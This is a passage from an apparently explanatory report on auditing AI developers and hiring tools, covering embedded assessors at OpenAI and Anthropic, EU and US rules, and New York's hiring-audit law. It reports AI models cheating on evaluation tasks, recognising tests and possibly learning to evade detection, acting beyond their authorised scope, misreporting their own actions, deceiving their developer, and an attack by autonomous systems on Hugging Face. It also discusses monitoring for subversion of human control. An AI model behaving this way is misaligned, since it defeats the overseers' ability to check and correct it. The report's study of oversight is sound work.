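|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It had access to the model's raw reasoning, which is more than most outsiders get, but this could not fix tasks that the model could cheat on. METR still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

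Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI saw new types of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests from what it learned.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. It adds that testing just before release could not have caught incidents like the 2026 attack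 on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion, since it sells a monitoring product and wanted the deeper access it was arguing for, but OpenAI's own account of failures in internal use supports the point.

Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. METR observed this in GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that this awareness affects how models behave.

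This makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks nobody can determine whether this has happened with an ordinary test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

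### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since given outsiders access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In September the leading companies went further and promised assessors "employee-like" access. These embedded assessors work on a company's premises with some of its internal tools and records.

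Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants assessors to see what it withholds and publish their conclusions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic.

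On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors, each with a narrower task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the table, Anthropic's terms come from EconoTimes, and OpenAI's come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

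| Assessor | Access | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
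| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it seems closer to consultancy than to an audit, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

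OpenAI can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked, in its September principles, for time to fix findings before they are published. The November terms include "responsible disclosure periods". Security researchers accept similar delays so that a company can repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. A delay is reasonable when the finding is a trick that defeats a safeguard, but less so when the finding is that the company never ran a certain test, because publishing that would not help attackers.

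Critics say the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

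Apollo Research can't publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. A fair reason for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken. But suppose an engineer told an assessor that the monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and the assessor had no access to that week's monitoring records, Apollo Research could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limits the conclusions.

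Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's assessors spent roughly as much time on Anthropic as 2.5 full-time employees would have, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. In their first results, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

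METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that depends on it and have to trust METR.

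This is still better than the arrangement in June, when OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI did not change METR's conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A ban on vetoes matters more than the number of redactions, because a company with a veto can suppress an unfavourable report. The next most useful safeguard would be letting someone other than the company decide what counts as confidential. Transluce has part of this safeguard, since a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report and can hear complaints about redactions.

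These assessments may not count as audits at all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. More access can't supply the missing standard, because an assessor who could read every file at Anthropic would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

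Apollo Research has tried to narrow this gap. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that set out to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and at OpenAI it will examine four:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

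The third claim has the same form as the employer's claim that a recruiter approved every rejection. One recorded attempt at subversion would contradict it. To support the claim, Apollo Research would have to show that OpenAI's records cover all internal use in a stated period and that someone would recognise subversion in them, which depends partly on the fourth claim. If the monitoring covered only some of the models' work, the correct verdict would be "undecidable". Apollo Research can publish that verdict because its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

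## Checking how a company governs risk

Apollo Research's claim about monitoring is partly a claim about OpenAI as an organisation, because monitoring works only if someone reads the alerts and has the power to act on them. An auditor can examine such arrangements at any company. She can audit the hiring tool's vendor rather than one version of the tool, by asking how the vendor looks for risks, who decides whether a risk is acceptable, and what happens when a version fails a test. These risk governance procedures may stay the same for years while the tool changes every month, so auditing them is attractive when a system is too complex or changeable to specify in full.

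Some faults also leave no visible trace in a finished model. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training data that an attacker has tampered with. It concludes that auditors need to examine the process as well as the product, as regulators do with medicines and nuclear power.

### Management-based regulation

Much of the theory comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). A regulator can tell firms which technology to use, set a result they must achieve, or require them to plan how they will control their risks, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. For hiring tools, a technology rule might ban a certain type of model, and a performance rule might require women's pass rate to be at least four fifths of men's. A management rule would require the vendor to work out how its tool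 could treat applicants unfairly, choose remedies and check that they work.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the case for a management rule is strongest when the government can't measure the result cheaply and firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technology suits them all. If the result is easy to measure, a performance rule is usually better, because firms can find the cheapest way to achieve it.

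Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI in general meets both conditions. For instance, a fixed rule against using race as an input would not stop a model from using postcodes to discriminate. But they accept that narrow systems can undergo ordinary performance tests, such as the braking test every car must pass.

The argument therefore applies to only part of the hiring tool. An authority can measure pass rates, so requiring a certain ratio between them would be more direct than requiring a plan. The plan is more useful for faults that nobody has thought to measure yet, such as hidden text in CVs. The argument is much stronger for the most capable general-purpose models, because their worst possible harms are rare or have never happened.

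Firms also need a reason to plan honestly. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. It plans if

E(*M*) − *C* > −*P*₁

and carries out the plan if

*M* > −*P*₂

Here *C* is the cost of planning, *M* is what the firm gains or loses by carrying out the plan, and E(*M*) is what it expects *M* to be beforehand. *P*₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and *P*₂ is the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing.

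Suppose a proper risk analysis costs the vendor €30,000, and the vendor expects to gain €10,000 from any resulting improvements. It will do the analysis only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds €20,000. Suppose the vendor does the analysis and finds that the tool misreads foreign driving licences, and that fixing the fault would cost €50,000 more than the vendor would gain. The vendor will fix it only if the expected penalty for leaving it exceeds €50,000. If the authority catches one such vendor in 20, the fine must exceed €1 million to make the repair worthwhile.

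The second penalty also gives a vendor a reason to avoid discovering that it needs expensive repairs, or to leave them out of its plan. The authority therefore has to judge whether the vendor's analysis was thorough. Coglianese and Lazer admit that this is hard, because the conditions that call for management rules also make it difficult for officials to say what good management is.

### The record in food safety

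Some of the best evidence on management rules comes from American food regulation. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point, and record whether they stayed within it.

Coglianese and Lazer report that the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet *Salmonella* became 10 to 60 per cent less common in the department's samples, depending on the product, and the combined rate of seven bacterial foodborne illnesses fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001.

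Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't control for other causes. The department also set direct limits on *Salmonella*, and that performance rule may have caused some of the improvement. The evidence for a Massachusetts pollution law has the same problem. The state reported an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions after it required firms to plan reductions, but many neighbouring states without such a law also did better than the national average. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that link planning laws to lower toxic air pollution and the food rules to fewer illnesses.

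So management rules can probably reduce harm, even when firms follow them badly. But officials in these fields could count bacteria and measure emissions, so they would eventually have noticed if the plans had achieved nothing. Nobody has a similar test for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a poor plan could go undetected for much longer.

FDA inspectors visited fish processors once a year and examined one product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. An auditor of an AI company can avoid this problem by visiting when the company is deciding whether to release a new version.

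### The duties in EU law

Article 9 of the EU AI Act is a management rule that requires the vendor of the hiring tool to identify and estimate risks, adopt measures against them, and repeat this throughout the tool's life. The vendor must first try to remove a risk through design, then control what remains, and inform and train the employer. For CVs that the tool can't open, the vendor could add support for more file types, send every CV with a blank score to a recruiter, and mention the problem in the manual. If the vendor has only mentioned it in the manual, an auditor can ask to see the reasons for rejecting the other two measures.

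CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, lists the records a vendor would need, including a risk management plan, a test plan, and an evaluation of the overall remaining risk. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Vendors must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify an acceptable level. An auditor could therefore verify that the vendor decided before testing to tolerate one unread CV in 1,000 and held back a version that exceeded this limit, but not that the limit is low enough.

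Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures that cover design, testing, data, incident reports and staff responsibilities. A draft standard for such systems, prEN 18286 of October 2025, defines quality as compliance with the Act, which is narrower than the usual sense of satisfying customers. The draft takes its definition of an audit from ISO/IEC, which includes a company's audits of itself. It also defines a system as effective to the extent that the company does what it planned and achieves the planned results, so a company with modest plans could be rated highly effective.

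Complaints are a good way to test such a system. The draft describes a corrective action as one that removes the cause of a failure and prevents it from happening again. The auditor can pick ten complaints from rejected applicants and check whether the vendor found the cause, corrected it and retested in each case. If nine of them led only to a reply, the vendor's complaints procedure rarely leads to corrective action.

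The EU's code of practice has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs the final version, published in July 2025, commits to define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, decide before a release whether the risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on the model. It must also assign responsibility for managing the risk and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. As with the hiring tool, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

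### The duties in California, New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes three state laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, precautions, protection of model weights and internal governance. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its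 risk assessments.

Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further than both by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state.

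| Duty | What an auditor can verify | Type of finding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, EU Article 9 | The vendor set its criteria before the test and applied them to a release | Procedure and decision |
| Quality management, EU Article 17 | Staff followed the written procedures in a sample of complaints | Procedure |
| EU code of practice | The developer compared a model with its own risk levels before release | Procedure and decision |
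| State laws, safety frameworks | The developer did for a particular model what its framework promised | Procedure and decision |
| State laws, incident reports | The developer reported the incidents that occurred, and did so on time | Result and procedure |

Only the last row concerns harm or dangerous behaviour that has already occurred. To judge that row, an auditor needs to check the reports against another record of incidents, such as monitoring alerts or customers' complaints, to find any that the company didn't report.

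Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. A developer can hardly break a promise to take "appropriate action", unlike a promise to stop training at a certain test score. The auditor should compare successive versions of the framework and ask the company about every number it has removed.

### Testing a framework

A framework is only useful if it can change what a company does. An auditor can test this by looking for four things:

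1. A threshold that the company fixed before it saw the result.
2. A measurement that shows whether the system has crossed the threshold.
3. A named person who decides what to do, and who has the power to stop a release.
4. A case in which the threshold changed a decision.

The vendor's framework might forbid any release that lowers women's pass rate by more than two points from the last audited version. The vendor tests each new version on 2,000 stored applications, and its head of compliance decides whether to release it. In May 2028, a new version lowers the rate by three points. The head of compliance refuses to release it, and the developers correct it over the next three weeks. The auditor should be able to find records of the test result, the refusal and the delayed release, dated in that order.

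If the vendor has no such case, perhaps no version ever failed, or nobody acted when one did. The auditor can find out by arranging for the release team to receive a version with a deliberate fault, such as one that deducts ten points for a gap in employment. A senior manager has to know about the exercise and be ready to stop the faulty version from reaching real applicants. For developers of large models, Manheim and colleagues suggest comparing a written prediction of the model's abilities, made before training, with the results afterwards. If the results are very different from the prediction, the developer probably based its precautions on the wrong expectations.

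OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, does fairly well on the four points for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at the framework's "Critical" threshold can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI measures this with its own evaluations. In the 2025 version of the framework, as AiNews describes it, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

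The threshold also seems to have changed what OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company could not rule out that its Astra model was at the Critical level. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The quick release did not by itself breach the framework, since the threshold called for stronger safeguards, not a permanent halt, but OpenAI decided for itself whether the safeguards were strong enough.

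The 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so an auditor should also ask whether it has ever done so. She should ask which framework governed the decision too, because OpenAI has two. OpenAI (2026) introduced the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. In it, OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and may go beyond what the law requires. A company could therefore break a promise in one document while complying with the other.

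### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the news first, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking for further directions.

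Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One concerned whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it correctly reported its own actions. Here is how the case fares on the four points:

| Element | What OpenAI made known | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | Not where the bar was, or whether OpenAI had set it before the tests |
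| Measurement | Worse results than its predecessor in two evaluations | Not the results, which they had to take on trust |
| Person who decided | The head of safety systems explained the decision | Not who made it, or whether anyone had objected |
| Changed decision | OpenAI cancelled the October release | That the release did not take place |

In the August case, the hacking threshold was public and clearly defined, and OpenAI released the model. By contrast, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't connect that decision to a rule. The main thresholds in the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI's ability to improve itself, but not deception. Doing worse than the previous model counts as a failure only if someone decided beforehand that the new model had to do at least as well.

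OpenAI's safety explanation is the most plausible one, because a company trying to hide a commercial decision would be unlikely to announce that its model was deceptive. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI, also says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. Cost or a better model on the way could still have been a reason, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The safety explanation is also OpenAI's own, and the outside assessors with deeper access were not announced until mid-November.

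The law would probably not have made OpenAI explain itself publicly. California requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but not when it keeps the model inside the company. The public therefore learns least about the models that a company considers too dangerous to sell, even if its staff still use them. The state does receive regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If a model deceives its own developer, that can count as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

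A safety case for each training run would give an auditor more to check. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Once the framework exists, an auditor could check whether each document was dated before training resumed.

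### Whether companies keep their promises

Direct evidence on whether AI companies follow their frameworks is scarce, because outsiders seldom see the decisions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence. It scored 16 companies on eight promises to the American government, using what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so the study may understate how many promises companies keep.

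AI companies' safety frameworks are often too vague to violate. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and they scored between 8 and 35 per cent. Companies generally didn't quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make them pause development. If a framework doesn't specify when to pause, an auditor can't establish whether the company paused at the right point.

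Neither study followed a particular decision from test result to release. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came closer, but METR had read the private version. A proper study of adherence would need similar access at several companies. The study could be small, since a developer that makes ten major releases a year has only ten decisions to check.

### Audits as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. A successful audit then reassures the public whether or not the work has improved. This criticism applies especially to audits of risk governance, which are designed to examine control systems. The vendor could hold monthly risk meetings and keep excellent minutes without ever changing its tool.

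Manheim and colleagues similarly write that internal auditing at AI companies "easily becomes safety-washing", which makes a company look safe without making it safer. They think outside audits are better, but only with credible standards, and that standards industry writes for itself lack credibility. They also worry about fixed standards, because a standard written for one version of ChatGPT would have been inadequate a year later. Coglianese and Lazer, who favour management rules, concede that firms may treat planning as a "paper exercise".

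Defenders can point to the meat plants, where food became safer even though the paperwork was terrible. If the planning helped, it did so without producing the tidy files that Power's critics would expect. But this defence also weakens the case for auditing the files, since the public would have learned very little from 44 failed reviews about whether its chicken was getting safer.

It would be better for auditors to look for delayed releases than to rely on neat minutes. Minutes are easy to produce, whereas delaying a release costs money, so a company is less likely to do it just to impress an auditor. Manheim and colleagues also recommend looking at safety culture, as American aviation regulators do when they ask employees how important safety is in their work. An auditor could privately ask the vendor's engineers whether they have ever tried to stop a release, and what happened to those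 who did.

An auditor who reviews a vendor's risk governance should also measure results where possible. For example, the governance audit can usefully add to a comparison of men's and women's pass rates, but it is a poor substitute for one. The audit report should also state its finding narrowly. An employer learns much more from "The vendor stopped one of its 12 releases this year under a threshold that it chose itself" than from a certificate of good risk management, and the vendor would find that statement harder to use in an advertisement.

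## Finding competent auditors and enforcing the duties

The hiring tool's vendor could have precise claims, complete logs and an honest release policy, and still never be audited. Someone has to require the audit, find a competent auditor, and check that the audit happens. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, and its experience shows how easily such a law can fail.

### New York's law on hiring tools

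*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest group rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate it selects men complies as long as it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

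The duties fall on employers, not on the vendors that most of them rent their tools from. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the employer with 2,000 applications a day were in New York, the law would cover its tool, because the agent rejects everyone who scores below 60. If recruiters instead gave the score the same weight as driving experience, the law would not cover the tool, and no outsider could tell which way the employer was using the score.

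In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues checked what they found:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants. But some of that software may not score applicants, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

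### Why silence is uninformative

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the 18 audits, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The rate would be 90 per cent if 20 employers did, but 6 per cent if 300 did. Some of the 18 employers that published audits may also have had no duty to do so. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

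Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behaviour in a way that counting audits would not reveal.

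Some employers probably hide bad results. The published audits contained 386 ratios, and only nine were below the four-fifths mark. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Not publishing can be rational, because a lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.7 against the employer in a discrimination case, whereas Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year. The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below four fifths once they allowed for applicants whose sex or ethnicity was missing from the data.

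The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with the reasons. An employer could still lie, but publishing neither would be a violation, and the authority would have a specific claim to check.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*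 adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations, involving such things as the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. All 32 companies had published something. Employers that had published nothing would have been harder to find and were perhaps committing worse violations.

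The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells such audits, the department refused to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them.

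Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It defends companies in such investigations, so it has a reason to warn of stricter enforcement, but it also points out that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Wright and colleagues had written that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it to. If the department can use subpoenas to investigate hiring tools, it can ask employers how much weight their recruiters give the scores, which it can't learn from their websites.

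### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with scope. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it is clear which services need a yearly independent audit. The first 19 services published their audit reports in late 2024. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), three of the Big Four accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of those audits.

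These auditors mostly let the platforms define terms that the law leaves undefined, such as "timely". *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes an agreement under which EY would give Meta no opinions on how to interpret the law. EY's criteria were the law's own words and, where available, the platform's definitions, such as Facebook's definition of "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours.

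Platforms may not target advertisements at users by profiling them if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the users are minors. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Checkbox* that Meta's auditors judged certainty by the age a user had stated, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the service tells minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure. Both companies passed. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted that it lacked evidence. The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, but it suggests that a company can get a worse result because its auditor is candid. Chapman (2025) similarly concluded in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that an audit's effectiveness depends on which firm does it and how key terms are defined.

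X, formerly Twitter, had a different kind of auditor, FTI Consulting. FTI used readability tests to check whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, and it stated the benchmark. Readers could object to the benchmark, but they at least know what X had to achieve.

Most of the other auditors also declined to judge duties that the Commission was already investigating, because it might have evidence they had not seen. Facebook's audit left out 14 provisions for this reason. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law, and Albert suspects that the auditors feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Their caution is understandable, but it meant the audits did not assess the duties where there was most reason to doubt compliance.

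FTI judged those duties anyway and gave X negative conclusions on how it assessed and reduced risks to society. X refused to carry out the recommendations and replaced FTI with BDO, which issued no conclusions on the matters under investigation. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that X's second audit gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but its overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations.

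Across all services, the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the two rounds. KPMG calls this steady improvement, and some of the drop probably is, because platforms had a year to correct their faults. But more lenient auditing would also lower the share, and KPMG is one of the auditors.

The audits have led to little visible enforcement. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. Albert notes that the Commission bases its fines on its own legal findings, though audits can supply background. The audit reports are clearly useful for revealing the platforms' private definitions, so a regulator that thinks 72 hours is too slow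 can now object.

### Who may assess systems under the EU AI Act

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers must assess their own systems for most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessment by a notified body. Because most of the standards are late, self-assessment isn't yet a realistic option for these providers. AI in products covered by Annex I follows the procedure for the product, so a notified body will assess the software in many medical devices.

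A notified body must be independent of the provider, although the provider chooses and pays it. It must also have competent staff and not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. The Commission lists notified bodies in NANDO, a public database. A provider should check there that the body's designation covers AI, since a body designated only for lifts has no authority to assess face recognition systems.

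The act also lets a provider decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This resembles the discretion in New York, but the provider must write down its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The hiring tool evaluates applicants from their personal data, so its vendor could hardly claim the exemption.

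### Illinois and the missing profession

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of the largest model developers, starting in 2028. The law also regulates access to the audit results and their retention and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A Chicago Tribune column, republished in Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist".

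The objection has force because both qualities the auditor needs are hard to define. SB 315 requires an independent auditor, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, finds no consensus on what "independent auditor" means. New York requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. An auditing firm could meet that requirement and still hope the client will hire it again next year.

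Finding competent auditors is just as difficult. An accountant knows how to trace an approval through several sets of records, but probably not how to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A machine-learning researcher is likely to have the opposite strengths. A sensible audit team would include both, and its report should state who tested what.

Still, Illinois doesn't need thousands of auditors. Few developers have revenue above $500 million a year, so a modest number of good teams would be enough. The organisations now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could supply some of the people, as long as nobody audits safeguards they helped design. Legal duties also create demand for auditors. Wright and colleagues credit Local Law 144 with opening a market for algorithm auditors, though the Comptroller's 17 findings suggest that a new market doesn't guarantee good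 work. A shortage of auditors would be a much stronger objection to a law that required outside audits of every hiring tool in Europe.

### Lessons from financial auditing

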